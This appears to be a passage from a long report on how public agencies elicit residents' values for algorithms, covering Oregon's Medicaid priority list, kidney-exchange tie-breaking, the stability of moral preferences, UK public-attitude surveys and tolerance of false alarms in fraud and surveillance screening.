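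An earlier Californian survey, which Oregon had adapted, put the loss from confinement to a bed or wheelchair at 0.077. The Californian analysts counted this loss in addition to the patient's symptoms, so neither figure is obviously right. Still, the sevenfold difference shows that an agency can conclude little from one such number without knowing how the researchers obtained it.

Better data might not have saved the list. Baron and Ubel cite the physician David Hadorn's argument that people follow a "rule of rescue", giving priority to lives in immediate danger even when the money could produce more health elsewhere. DiPrete and Coffman similarly concluded that the formula could estimate the cost of treating a condition but not how important the treatment was.

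To test another explanation, Baron and Ubel had 70 people rate 16 treatments, from wart removal to a liver transplant, with and without information about cost. Each person then saw a ranking based on their own ratings with costs included, and 47 wanted to change it. They tended to move expensive and highly beneficial treatments up. The ranking still showed the costs, but people seem to have considered them less than when they made the ratings. The effect was weak, with average correlations of about 0.1, so it could explain only a small part of Oregon's trouble. Still, people may reject a ranking even when it accurately reflects what they said.

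### What replaced the formula

The commission sorted treatments into 17 categories and ranked the categories, guided mainly by public input. Treatments that prevent death from an acute illness and bring full recovery came first, and treatments that bring little or no improvement came last. Within each category, the commission ranked treatments by effectiveness and cost, then moved individual items by hand. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that the new list had 709 entries and that the legislature had agreed to fund the first 587, which left out surgery for a slipped disc, at number 588.

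Federal officials then objected to the telephone survey. According to DiPrete and Coffman, government lawyers feared that respondents' prejudices against disabled people had influenced the list, and that this could breach the Americans with Disabilities Act. Commissioners denied any bias but agreed to remove the survey data so that the programme could go ahead. DiPrete and Coffman say that public values still reached the list through the commissioners' judgement, though that is hard to check. The public meetings were a poor substitute for the survey, since 56% of the people who attended worked in health care and fewer than 10% had incomes below the poverty line.

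A new formula took effect in 2008. The Oregon Health Authority's *Prioritization Methodology* (2013) gives it as

score = category weight × sum of impacts × effectiveness × need for treatment

The category weights run from 100 for maternity and newborn care to 1 for inconsequential care. The impacts include healthy life, suffering and effects on other people. Treatment for schizophrenia scores 75 × 16 × 3 × 1 = 3,600, while treatment for a mild sprain scores 5 × 2 × 2 × 0.1 = 2. The formula multiplies its main terms, so a treatment with no effectiveness scores zero however serious the condition. Under an additive formula, such a treatment could still score above zero.

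Commissioners moved fewer than 5% of the entries by hand under this method, compared with more than 70% under the previous one. Because the commission set the category weights itself, the low figure shows that the formula matches the commission's judgement, but is little evidence of whether it matches the public's.

Oregon is ending the ranking for legal reasons. The federal government has told the state to stop using it by 1 January 2027 and to cover medically necessary services within broad categories, as other states do, according to the Oregon Health Authority's *Oregon Health Plan (OHP) Benefit Update Project*. The legislature had not moved the funding line since 2012.

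### Lay people's choices in a kidney exchange

Some patients who need a kidney have a friend or relative who is willing to donate but medically incompatible. A kidney exchange matches these pairs so that each donor can give to a patient in another pair. A computer looks for the set of swaps that produces the most transplants. Sometimes several sets tie, and the computer needs another rule to choose between them.

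Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues used lay people's judgements to break those ties in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020). They first asked 100 online workers to name four patient characteristics that should affect priority and four that should not. Age had the most mentions in favour (80, with 10 against), followed by health behaviour, such as diet and drug use (53 and 5), and general health (44 and 9). The researchers kept only these three, as having dependents had far fewer mentions in favour (18, with 5 against).

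Another 289 workers then chose between imaginary patients. Each patient was 30 or 70 years old, before diagnosis had consumed either one alcoholic drink a month or five a day, and was otherwise healthy or had skin cancer in remission. Every participant judged all 28 pairs of the eight profiles. They chose the otherwise healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank in 94% of the comparisons that included that profile, and the 70-year-old heavy drinker with a history of cancer in 6%.

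To turn the choices into scores, the team used the Bradley-Terry model, a close relative of the logit model, in which the probability of choosing patient A over patient B is

P(A) = p_A / (p_A + p_B)

The top profile scored 1, and the second, a 30-year-old who rarely drank but had had cancer, scored 0.236. The model therefore predicts that 81% of people would choose the first patient over the second. This does not mean that they consider the first patient's life four times as valuable as the second's. Participants had never compared one patient with two, so Freedman and colleagues' algorithm first finds the largest possible number of transplants, then uses the scores only to choose among the sets of swaps that achieve it.

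The team ran 20 simulations of five years of matching. The algorithm matched about 61.7% of pairs with or without the scores. Without them, it matched every profile at about that rate, but with them it matched the top profile nearly twice as often as the bottom one.

Nearly all of this change affected pairs already hard to match because the patient had type O blood or the donor had type AB. As with lungs, type O patients need a type O donor, and type AB donors can give only to type AB patients. Other pairs had a good chance of a match under either version. So the participants' views about age and drinking hardly affected an easily matched 70-year-old, but greatly reduced the chance of a match for one with type O blood. Nobody had asked participants about blood type, and they could not have foreseen this effect from the questions. The algorithm helped some hard-to-match patients at the expense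 of others, although Robertson, Albiston and colleagues, in *Expressiveness, Cost, and Collectivism*, describe it as improving outcomes for hard-to-match patients.

When the researchers replaced the exact scores with evenly spaced numbers from 1 down to 0.993, keeping the profiles in the same order, the results were almost the same. This should reassure anyone who doubts that a survey can measure the strength of people's preferences. But the result depends on using the scores only to break ties. In a formula that adds up several criteria, a small change in one weight can reorder the applicants, as it did with the two applicants for one home.

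Freedman and colleagues present the study as a proof of concept and advise against using their weights in a real exchange. Their participants may not represent the general public, and they had no expert advice on how skin cancer in remission affects a patient's survival.

### Attributes, forced choices and scales

Different questions would probably have changed some of these results. The first kidney survey gave age as an example of a characteristic that a policy might consider, which may have increased the number of people who named it. Only nine people said a criminal record should count, but the researchers suspect more would have agreed if they had been asked directly, because few people think of criminal records when the subject is health. In the second survey, someone who cared most about whether a patient had young children had no way to show it.

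Participants in the kidney and housing experiments also could not answer "neither". In the kidney survey, someone who thought age should not count still had to choose between a 30-year-old and a 70-year-old who were alike in every other way. If everyone considered two patients equally deserving and picked at random, each would be chosen about half the time, but the same would happen if half the participants strongly preferred one patient and half the other. An agency might use a lottery in the first case, but a lottery would not settle the dispute in the second. An "equal claim" option would help distinguish the two cases.

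People can also express different priorities when they choose between options than when they supply a number. Baron and Ubel describe a study of two road safety programmes, one that saved 100 lives for $55 million and one that saved 30 for $12 million. Most people chose the first. Other participants had to say how many lives the expensive programme would need to save to be as good as the cheap one, and they usually gave a number above 100, which implies that the cheap programme was better. According to Baron and Ubel, people who choose focus on the most prominent attribute, here lives, whereas people who supply a number also consider the cost.

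On rating scales, people tend to exaggerate minor problems. In one survey, people rated a small hand cyst that caused mild pain about once a month at 92 on a scale from 0 (death) to 100 (perfect health). If that rating were taken literally, curing 13 such cysts would do more good than saving a life. Ratings like this would push minor treatments up a list such as Oregon's.

Asking people to choose between groups of patients can produce very different answers from asking them to rate an illness. Someone may rate an illness as halfway between death and good health, which implies that curing 100 cases is worth saving 50 lives, yet prefer saving 25 lives to curing those 100 cases. An agency allocating treatment between patients has good reason to ask people to choose between groups, because that is closer to the decision it has to make.

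### Preference languages and deliberation

Robertson and colleagues call the structure in which people must state their wishes a "preference language". They studied two US school districts where parents rank schools and an algorithm assigns the places. Over two years, they conducted 27 interviews with parents and with people who helped parents enrol their children.

Researchers found that a ranked list of schools limits what parents can say about their needs. It also takes time and information to complete, so parents with fewer resources find it harder to use well. And because each list concerns one family's child, parents cannot use it to ask for integrated schools across the district. In San Francisco, segregation increased after the district introduced its assignment system, though other factors may have contributed. Assigning students based on these lists had not produced the diversity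 that officials wanted, and in 2018 the district voted to redesign the system.

Methods that let people say more tend to get fewer participants. A pairwise comparison takes seconds and works for thousands of people, but they can weigh only the attributes shown on the screen. Residents can raise anything at a public hearing, but they need a free evening and some confidence. In Oregon, most of those who came were health workers.

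Robertson and colleagues recommend discussion, which could help people work out a shared aim before they state individual preferences. They cite an experiment in which a group used an algorithm to divide up tasks. Participants found it hard to put numbers on their preferences and relied on error-prone shortcuts. In that experiment and a related one about sharing goods, people wanted to talk and find a compromise that they liked better than the algorithm's. This is evidence that people want to deliberate, but it does not show how deliberation would change the weights in a public system. Participants in the housing and kidney studies answered alone, as did the survey respondents in Oregon, where the commissioners deliberated afterwards and could overrule the results.

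### Are the preferences there before the question?

These effects support the claim that people often form their preferences while answering. On this view, residents decide how much weight to give urgency based on what the question presents, so whoever writes the questions influences the algorithm's objective.

Some answers seem to stay similar even when the way of asking changes. Kube and colleagues estimate that about two-thirds of their participants would have kept to the same principle whether or not they had seen predictions beforehand. The Office of Technology Assessment was able to compare the weights given to 27 health states in surveys in Oregon and California. For 15 of them, the Oregon weight was within 20% of the California weight, even though the surveys were about 15 years apart and used different methods. Some of that agreement may be misleading, because Oregonians were asked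 to imagine each problem as permanent and Californians to imagine it lasting a day. Similar ratings may mean that people ignored those instructions.

Careful design can also reduce known distortions. Baron and Ubel report earlier research in which people said whether a condition was closer to death or to normal health before rating it. Their ratings of different conditions became more consistent with one another, and they exaggerated minor problems less.

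Giving people feedback on their choices is another remedy. In the study of shift workers, Lee and colleagues asked participants to set their own weights and then compare pairs of schedules. Afterward, participants saw the weights a computer had inferred from their choices, how accurately those weights predicted their answers, and an example of the ranking the weights would produce. The researchers found that this process helped workers discover what they wanted, and they recommend comparing pairs for people who do not yet have stable preferences. However, people can check a preference about their own shifts against experience more easily than a view about who should get a kidney.

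An agency could likewise show residents which people would gain and lose under their answers, then let them revise. But the revised answers would not necessarily be better, because people in Baron and Ubel's experiment revised their lists partly because they were paying less attention to cost. Residents would need to see what each change would take from someone else, and the agency would have to decide in advance whether to count the first answer or the revised one.

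A language model could carry out this kind of exchange as a conversation. Residents could explain their concerns in their own words and correct the priorities the model inferred, which might let them say more without learning a scoring scheme. However, the model's follow-up questions could influence their answers, as survey wording does, so residents would still need to check the resulting weights against concrete cases.

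An agency might also use language models to simulate residents, for instance to test a questionnaire cheaply. The simulation would need to capture how people's answers change and differ, not just their average. In the housing experiment, it would have to reproduce the rise from 34% to 65% after exposure to predictions, as well as the division between the two types. Even an accurate simulation would only predict what residents might say, without giving them any part in the decision.

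## Do residents' priorities and concerns stay the same over time?

An agency that surveys residents once and builds their answers into a scoring rule assumes that they would answer the same way next month and in ten years. But a person may answer the same question differently on two days because the choice is close or she is tired. Opinion across the whole population may also shift, and people may come to care about new things because they have lived with an algorithm and seen what it does. An agency can deal with inconsistent answers by questioning the same person more than once, and with a shift in opinion by updating the weights. To capture new concerns, it needs to ask different questions.

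### The same person, asked again

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked online participants which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. Each session had 60 pairs of patients, and people took part in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared in every session, with the order shuffled to make the repetition less noticeable. In the larger of the two studies (52 people analysed), the patients differed in characteristics such as years of life gained, time on the waiting list and number of elderly dependents.

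On the three repeated pairs that almost everyone agreed about, participants kept to their answers at least 99% of the time. On the three that divided them, they departed from their own usual answer 12 to 14% of the time. Only five of the 52 participants never changed an answer on any of the six pairs.

Those percentages make people look more consistent than they would in a survey that asked them twice. If someone picks patient A 86% of the time, and their answers on different days are independent, two of their answers will differ about 24% of the time (2 × 0.86 × 0.14).

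On the divisive pairs, people took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice than over those that matched it (for one pair, an average of 13.7 seconds compared with 9.1), which suggests that carelessness was not the main cause. They were also less consistent when their other answers implied that they gave the two patients nearly equal priority. Boerstler and colleagues point out that this is a problem for estimating weights, because close choices provide the most information about the point at which a person's preference switches from one patient to the other.

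The researchers then fitted a separate statistical model to each person's answers from each session, and used the models to predict that person's choice in all 5.76 million possible pairs. Two models of the same person predicted the same choice in about 80% of the pairs, compared with 73% for models of different people. The seven-point gap is small, but it probably understates how consistent people are, because the comparison between people used models fitted to all of each person's sessions. Those models had up to ten times as much data and so less random error.

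Some of the disagreement between sessions also comes from fitting a model to only 60 answers. To measure this, the team generated answers from a fixed rule. Models fitted to different sessions of those answers agreed only 89% of the time, so about 11 of the 20 points of disagreement could arise even if a person never changed her mind. The other nine may reflect real changes, though real people's rules may also be harder to estimate than the artificial one.

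A model fitted to one session is therefore fairly reliable for obvious cases but unreliable for close ones. In the earlier example of two applicants for one home, the decision changed at an urgency weight of 57%. A resident whose answers implied a weight of 60% one week and 55% the next would give the home to a different applicant each time. Averaging across many residents removes much of this noise if their answers shift independently. The problem is more serious when each participant has their own model, as at the Pittsburgh food charity.

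Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a larger version with eight patient characteristics and up to five sessions. They analysed the 404 of 1,410 participants who passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions. These participants changed their answers to repeated pairs 6 to 20% of the time on average, and more often when the pair involved more trade-offs. Models fitted to different sessions from the same person also agreed less when the sessions were further apart, although the correlation was weak (−0.12).

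People with less stable answers and fitted models were harder to predict. The researchers split participants at the median on two measures: how often their answers changed and how much their fitted models changed. Personal models had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. In three of four tests, errors for the unstable group also increased as the models got older. A median split always puts half of the participants on the unstable side of each measure, so it cannot show how common instability is.

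Participants who rarely changed their answers tended to rely on fewer characteristics as the sessions went on. This may be because they had worked out what mattered to them, in which case an agency should follow their later answers, or because they were tired and simplifying the task, in which case the earlier answers are better. Keswani and colleagues conclude that it is impossible to tell from a record of choices which explanation is right for a particular person.

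Asking people for their reasons can help. In interviews for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), two people changed their minds about whether a patient's dependents should count when asked to explain their view. Another, while thinking through a comparison, began to treat the hours a patient could work as a sign of quality of life after the transplant. An agency can at least discuss such a change with the person who made it. An agency with little time could repeat a few close pairs a week later, show people where their answers differ and ask which they stand by.

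### Changes in public opinion

Researchers usually check whether a population's views have changed by putting the same questions to a new sample. Two British research institutes have done this for specific uses of AI. The Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2023) reports a survey of over 4,000 adults in Britain in November 2022. The second edition, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), covers 3,513 adults across the UK in autumn 2024.

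The share of people concerned about using AI to assess eligibility for welfare benefits rose from 44% to 59% between the two surveys. NatCen, which ran the second survey, reports in its summary *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* that this was the sharpest rise among the six uses that both surveys covered.

Chance alone is very unlikely to produce a 15-point difference in samples of this size, but the two surveys were done differently. The second added Northern Ireland and deliberately recruited more people on low incomes, with few digital skills or from Black and Asian backgrounds, then weighted the results to match the population. *How do people feel about AI?*, a presentation by Modhvadia, one of the researchers, also shows that the first survey asked each person about only some of 17 uses of AI, whereas the second asked everyone about the same eight. People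 may worry less about a benefits algorithm if they have just been asked about autonomous weapons, which only the first survey included. The Ada Lovelace Institute itself calls the comparisons "indicative of trends, and not conclusive evidence".

Other answers hardly changed. People saw about as much benefit in most of the uses as before, and they still preferred explanations to greater accuracy. Concern about a welfare algorithm can therefore grow while people's views on what it should achieve stay the same. We can't tell from the 15-point rise whether urgency should have 55% or 60% of the weight in a score.

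The survey evidence is more useful as a guide to safeguards. In the second survey, 65% of people said they would be more comfortable with AI if they could appeal against its decisions. The share who said the same of laws and regulation rose from 62% to 72%. An agency would also need to look beyond the average, since 71% of Black respondents were concerned about AI in welfare decisions. Only 18% of the public had heard of this use before, so most people were reacting to the survey's description of it.

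The UK government has run a longer series of surveys since late 2021. *Public attitudes to data and AI* (2024), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), reports the fourth wave. Each wave questioned over 4,000 adults online and about 200 people with very little digital experience by telephone. Among the online group, trust in the government to act in people's best interests rose from 31% in August 2023 to 38% in summer 2024. Interviews for the later wave began shortly after a general election brought in a new government, so people may have been judging different politicians. Trust among the telephone group was only 22%, with no sign of a rise.

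Changing a survey question can also make opinion appear to change. UKAuthority's *Survey shows most people neutral on impacts of AI* reports that in the third wave 14% of people expected AI to affect society positively, 25% negatively and 58% neither way. In the fourth wave, the figures were 43%, 33% and 20%. DSIT had replaced the question between the two waves, so these figures don't show that optimism tripled in a year.

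The list of possible answers also affects the results. The tracker asks people to choose the three areas where governments most need to manage AI carefully. DSIT reports that more people are choosing welfare benefits, and fewer are choosing healthcare, the police and social care. But each person can choose only three areas, so healthcare can lose support simply because another area has become more worrying. The 2024 list also added the tax system as an option.

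More recent figures suggest that caution about AI in general is still growing slowly. King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* reports that the share of UK adults who think AI has more risks than benefits rose from 48% in October 2023 to 52% in June 2026. The later survey had 2,055 respondents, according to RAi UK, which helped commission it. If the earlier survey was a similar size and asked the same question, the margin of error on the change would be around three points, so the rise is probably real but small. DSIT (2026) has also begun a much larger annual survey, with 30,698 people in its first year, but it cannot show a trend until DSIT repeats it.

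### A snapshot of Allegheny County

National surveys cover AI in general or types of use, so they cannot show what residents think of their own county's algorithms. Lin, Schwanke and colleagues (2023) surveyed 1,566 residents for *The Public Algorithms Survey in Allegheny County* in April and May 2021, about eight months after the county began using its housing score. Only 8% said they knew of any algorithm that the county or the city of Pittsburgh used to help make decisions, but 73% were concerned about a lack of transparency and 65% about too little public involvement.

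Both main figures depend heavily on how the question was asked. When the researchers showed people a list of local algorithms, 52% recognised the smart traffic lights and only 34% had heard of none of them. The 73% agreed with a statement that began "I am concerned with 'black boxes'", wording that encourages people to agree. The respondents were also volunteers from a research registry, and only a fifth of those invited completed the survey. The team weighted the results by age, gender, ethnicity, education and income, but this cannot correct for volunteers' greater interest in public affairs.

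The survey's differences by sector and race are more informative than its totals. While 71% of residents agreed that governments should use algorithms in transport, only 37% agreed for social services. In several sectors, non-White residents were two to three times as likely as White residents to strongly disagree with governments using algorithms.

One survey cannot show whether concern about transparency was rising, falling or steady in 2021, and the county has since changed the weights in its housing score. If another team found a figure of 60% next year, it could say that concern had fallen only if it had asked the same question and recruited people in the same way. Lin and colleagues have given the county a baseline, which will become more useful if someone repeats the survey.

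### Values that change with experience

The philosophers Ibo van de Poel and Olya Kudina argue in *Understanding Technology-Induced Value Change* (2022) that technology can change values themselves. Drawing on the pragmatist John Dewey, they treat values as tools that people use to judge situations. A new technology can create a situation that existing values do not handle well, so people have to work out another way of judging it. If that way proves useful in other situations, it can become a new value or change an existing one.

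Suppose a researcher asks a resident what should decide who gets a home, before any housing score exists, and she mentions danger and waiting time. A few years later, a computer scores her from incomplete records, and she now thinks people should be able to see and correct their data. A survey that only asked her to reweigh danger and waiting time would miss this new concern.

It is debatable whether her values have changed. She may always have believed in fair treatment and have learned a new way officials can fail to provide it. Her survey answers would probably look the same in either case. Either way, the agency's repeat survey needs some open questions alongside the original list of criteria.

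Many people can learn such lessons at once from a scandal. In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, and the government resigned over it in January 2021. In Australia, the Robodebt scheme used averaged income figures to issue unlawful debts to hundreds of thousands of people who had received benefits.

However, a resignation or a court settlement does not measure what the wider public thinks. To show that a scandal changed attitudes, researchers would need answers to the same question from before and after it, and preferably a comparison group that the scandal did not reach. This is especially difficult in these two cases because the COVID-19 pandemic was affecting trust in governments at around the same time. A scandal might also change how many false alarms people accept without changing their general trust, or the reverse.

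Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 studies and concluded that trust in AI depends partly on the history of the institutions that use it. Scandals could therefore plausibly have a lasting effect on trust. But only 21 of the studies were about public administration, and the link between institutional history and trust does not show when trust was lost or how long it takes to recover.

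The British tracker also recorded reactions to a smaller scandal, a serious data breach at the police service in Northern Ireland in August 2023, around the time of the third wave. DSIT found that more people remembered news about data breaches in that wave, and that concern about breaches had also risen. A year later, among people who remembered a news story about data, the share naming a breach had fallen from 36% to 17%, but insecure data was still the most common worry, at 57%. People seem to have stayed worried after they forgot the news, although coverage of a fine for the police in May 2024 may have kept the subject in their minds.

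People in Northern Ireland were also less likely than Londoners to feel in control of their data, though the difference was only just statistically significant. DSIT suggests this could be connected with the breach. Losing a benefit because of a false accusation is much more serious than reading about a data leak, so attitudes might take longer to recover from an affair like Robodebt.

### Health values from the 1990s

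Survey answers can influence decisions long after they were collected. In 1993, researchers asked about 3,000 adults in the UK to compare ten years in various states of ill health with a shorter time in full health. If someone thought that ten years in a particular state was as good as seven healthy years, that state had a value of 0.7. Economists used the answers to build a table of values for the EQ-5D, a short questionnaire about mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain, and anxiety or depression.

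The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service in England on which treatments to fund, relied on this table into the 2020s. The youngest adults of 1993 are now in their fifties, and nobody younger than them had a say in the table.

A modest change in the value people give a health state can make a large difference to a treatment's cost-effectiveness. Suppose a £40,000 treatment moves a patient from a state valued at 0.5 to one valued at 0.7 for ten years. The gain equals two years of full health, at £20,000 each. If people today would value the worse state at 0.6, the gain is one year and the cost per year doubles to £40,000, even though the treatment works as well as before.

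In 2018, researchers published new values for England to replace the table, based on a more detailed version of the questionnaire. NICE declined to adopt them after reviewers raised concerns about data quality, and another valuation survey followed. Because the questionnaire and methods had changed as well as the population, researchers could not tell from the old and new values how far opinion had moved since 1993. An agency that expects to update its weights should keep some of the original questions, even if it has since found better ones.

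### When to ask again

This evidence doesn't establish a single right interval between surveys. An agency could repeat some questions within a few weeks to measure how much individuals waver, then run a larger survey every few years to see whether opinion has moved. Ideally, some of the same people would take part each time, since the average can stay steady even when people change their minds in opposite directions. The agency should ask sooner if there is a scandal or an important change, such as in the supply of homes or the use of the score.

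Some changes should not wait for a survey. If the US lung network had consulted the public before correcting the points for patients with type O blood, it would have prolonged an unintended problem. It is harder to justify changing the balance between the main criteria without asking the public again, as the network did in 2026.

A new survey can also create a problem for people already on the housing list. Suppose a city asks 1,000 residents how much urgency should count in its housing score and adopts their average answer, 60%. Five years later, another 1,000 residents average 57%. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 20 points, the margin of error on the change is about 1.8 points, so opinion has probably changed.

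In the earlier example, applicant A led applicant B 70 points to 68 when urgency had 60% of the weight. At 57%, B leads 68.6 to 68.5. A was next in line and has lost the home because other people's opinions shifted by three points. She may have turned down a room elsewhere because she expected to be housed soon. Frequent changes would also make it hard for staff to tell applicants how long they are likely to wait. But if the city keeps the old weight, B stays on the list because of a rule residents no longer support.

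The city could apply the new weight only to new applicants, but it would then have to compare people it had scored under different rules. Or it could let existing applicants keep the higher of their two scores for a year. A would then keep her 70 points and get the home instead of B. The city could also leave the weights alone unless the average moves by more than, say, five points, which would stop small shifts from reordering the list.

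How much protection A should have depends on how much waiting would harm B. Temporary protection is easier to defend when B has somewhere safe to live than when B is waiting for an organ and could die within months. The city should settle these arrangements before it runs the second survey, while nobody knows who will gain from them. It should also tell applicants when they join the list that the weights may change.

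## How many false alarms do people accept, and does their acceptance change?

A housing office can rank its applicants and stop when it runs out of homes, but an agency that looks for benefit fraud or child neglect has to decide how strong a suspicion must be before staff act on it. That decision depends on how bad people think a false alarm is compared with a missed case.

### Turning tolerance into a cut-off

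Suppose a model estimates that a benefit application has a probability p of being faulty. If staff flag it, there is a chance of 1 − p that they are troubling someone who did nothing wrong, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_false, where C_false is the harm of one false alarm. If they leave it alone, the expected cost is p × C_miss, where C_miss is the harm of one missed case. Flagging does less expected harm when

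p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

The cut-off probability depends only on how bad people judge a wrongful flag to be relative to a miss, so they don't have to put a value on either error separately. If people judge a wrongful flag ten times as bad as a miss, the cut-off is 10/11, or about 91%. If they judge the two equally bad, it is 50%. If they judge a miss ten times as bad as a wrongful flag, it is about 9%.

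The right cut-off can differ from one stage of a process to the next. Amsterdam uses camera cars to find parked vehicles whose drivers have not paid. *Contestable Camera Cars* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2023) explains that an inspector looks at four photos of each suspected vehicle before the city issues a fine, and the owner then has six weeks to appeal. A false alarm affects the driver only if the inspector misses it, in which case she has to spend time appealing or pay the fine. An agency could therefore use a low cut-off for sending a file to a reviewer and a much higher one for stopping a payment.

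The formula also assumes that the model's probabilities are accurate. If a model gives each of 100 applications a 91% chance of being faulty but only 60 are, staff will wrongly flag 40 people instead of nine.

### Why most flags can be wrong

When real cases are rare, even a fairly accurate test produces mostly false alarms. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 applications are faulty, and that a test catches 80% of these but wrongly flags 10% of the rest:

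| | Faulty | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 24 | 97 | 121 |
| Not flagged | 6 | 873 | 879 |
| Total | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |

If a test wrongly flags 10% of sound applications and 80% of its flags are false, an official could truthfully cite the first figure and a critic the second. People call both figures the "false alarm rate", so a survey about acceptable error has to specify which one.

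If staff know only that the test flagged an application, the chance that it is faulty is about 20%. Under the formula, that justifies a flag only if a miss is at least four times as bad as a false alarm (97 divided by 24). For people who consider a wrongful flag ten times as bad as a miss, a test that catches 24 faulty applications could wrongly flag no more than two of the 970 sound ones, rather than 97.

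The share of flags that are wrong also depends on how many applications are faulty. If applicants become more careful and only 15 applications in 1,000 are faulty, the same test catches 12 of them and wrongly flags about 98 others, so 89% of flags are wrong. Residents who had accepted the test might then reject it, even though they are no less tolerant of false alarms.

### Inferring the costs from comparisons

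Metric elicitation infers from pairwise comparisons how many times worse a person considers one kind of error than the other. In *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons*, Hiranandani, Boodaghians and colleagues (2018) propose showing someone the results of two classifiers and asking which she prefers. A classifier is a model that sorts cases into groups, such as "flag" and "do not flag".

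Suppose a resident compares the test above, which catches 24 faulty applications and wrongly flags 97 sound ones, with a stricter version that catches 15 and wrongly flags 20. If she prefers the first test, she thinks catching nine more faulty applications is worth 77 more false alarms, so she must consider a miss at least 8.6 times as bad as a false alarm. If she prefers the stricter version, her ratio is at most 8.6. The next question might compare the stricter version with one that catches 19 and wrongly flags 40, which would show whether her ratio is above or below 5.

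A computer can use these questions to search for the cut-off whose results she likes most, which reveals her cost ratio because each ratio has one best cut-off. As the cut-off rises from 0 to 1, she likes the results more until it reaches her favourite, and then less. The computer picks five evenly spaced cut-offs and asks her to compare the results of each with those of the next. Her answers show which half of the range contains her favourite, and the computer repeats the process on that half. Hiranandani and colleagues prove that the number of questions grows only with the logarithm of the precision required, and that no method based on such comparisons can improve on that rate.

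This basic version gives every false alarm the same weight. That assumption does not fit someone who would barely mind 20 wrongful flags but would find 97 outrageous.

*Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice* (Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2022) was the first study to try the method on people. Ten participants compared tests for breast cancer, using charts that showed how many of 100 patients each test classified correctly and incorrectly. The search took at most 20 comparisons per person. The table converts the resulting weights into cut-offs and cost ratios.

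| Cut-off for calling a patient high-risk | How many times as bad a miss is as a false alarm | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 31 | 2 |
| 12.5% or 14% | 6 or 7 | 6 |
| 33% | 2 | 1 |
| 36% | 1.8 | 1 |

All ten participants thought that missing a cancer was worse than a false alarm, but when interviewers asked how many times worse, none could answer with full confidence. They each made 15 further comparisons between randomly chosen tests, and the inferred weights correctly predicted at least 87% of these choices for nine participants and 73% for the other. This is encouraging, but the researchers had no other method to compare theirs with, and some of the random pairs may have been easy to predict with almost any weights. The participants were also highly educated and aged between 25 and 28.

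They also said the choices would have been easier if someone had described how each kind of error affects a patient, for example financially or emotionally. An agency asking about benefit checks would need to describe how each error affects people too. A false alarm in a cancer test usually leads to more tests for the patient's good, so a person who would accept six false alarms to avoid one missed cancer might accept far fewer wrongful investigations to avoid missing one case of fraud.

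### What people say they would accept

*Exploring Public's Perception of Safety and Video Surveillance Technology* (Rahimi Ardabili, Danesh Pazho and colleagues, 2023) asked people directly how much error they would tolerate in an AI system that looks for crime in camera footage. The survey covered 410 people at farmers' markets, church events and libraries in Charlotte, North Carolina, in August and September 2023. Participants watched a 30-second video of the system, then said whether they would trust it at different levels of error. Most would trust it if 10% of its alarms were false. They were split at 25%, and far fewer would trust it at 50%.

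The test for faulty applications would fall far short of this standard because 80% of its flags are wrong. To reduce that to 25% while still catching 24 faulty applications, it could wrongly flag only eight people. But the researchers asked about false alarms and missed crimes in separate questions, so participants could demand few of both without saying how many more missed crimes they would accept in return for fewer false alarms.

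Black and Asian respondents were more willing than White respondents to trust the system when half its alarms were false. Rahimi Ardabili and colleagues point out that these are the people the technology is most likely to misidentify. Building a policy on this result would be risky, because the team tested dozens of outcomes and only 41 respondents were Asian. If it holds up, though, an agency could not assume that the groups most exposed to false alarms will be the ones to object.

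A Finnish survey from April 2023 seems to show much greater tolerance. In *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance*, Wernick, Söderholm and colleagues (2025) questioned 1,550 adults about software that screens passengers for possible criminals and terrorists. Because terrorists and serious criminals are so rare, even software that was 99.9% accurate would flag an estimated 500,000 innocent passengers a year in the European Union.

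Each respondent read a scenario involving 200 air or ferry passengers, some of whom the software had flagged. Police had then investigated the flagged passengers and found one to 30 false alarms and zero to four real threats, with the numbers varying at random. Respondents chose between prioritizing catching criminals, even if this meant more false alarms, and protecting innocent passengers' privacy, even if this meant fewer alerts. If someone who had read about ten false alarms prioritized catching criminals, the researchers inferred that this person's limit was above ten. From all the answers, they estimated that people would accept about 26 false alarms per 200 air passengers and 22 per 200 ferry passengers. Women's limits were about 29% higher than men's.

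The Finnish figure of 26 in 200 is 13% of all passengers. That is close to the level most people in Charlotte would trust, but the Charlotte figure is a share of alarms. Measured that way, at least 87% of the Finnish flags are wrong, since there are 26 false alarms and at most four real threats. The surveys differ in country, technology and question, so the wording cannot explain the whole gap. Still, 26 passengers in 200 may sound tolerable to people who would object if told that nearly nine in ten flags were mistakes.

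The Finnish estimate is also less precise than it looks. Respondents saw at most 30 false alarms, so the statistical model extrapolated to estimate how many more the most security-minded people would accept. Respondents also accepted about as many false alarms when the police had found no real threats as when they had found four. If they had been weighing false alarms against missed threats, the number of real threats found should have mattered. They may instead have been expressing a general preference for security or privacy.

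Wernick and colleagues suggest that the figure is high for two other reasons: Finns trust their police, and people may discount a harm they expect to happen to someone else. The harm was also fairly mild, because the police in the scenario always recognised innocent passengers as innocent.

Criminal justice has an older version of the question. The English jurist William Blackstone wrote in the 1760s that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as letting a guilty one go free, the cut-off for conviction is a 91% probability of guilt. The British Social Attitudes survey has asked people since the 1980s which of these two mistakes is worse. The share who chose convicting the innocent fell over the following two decades.

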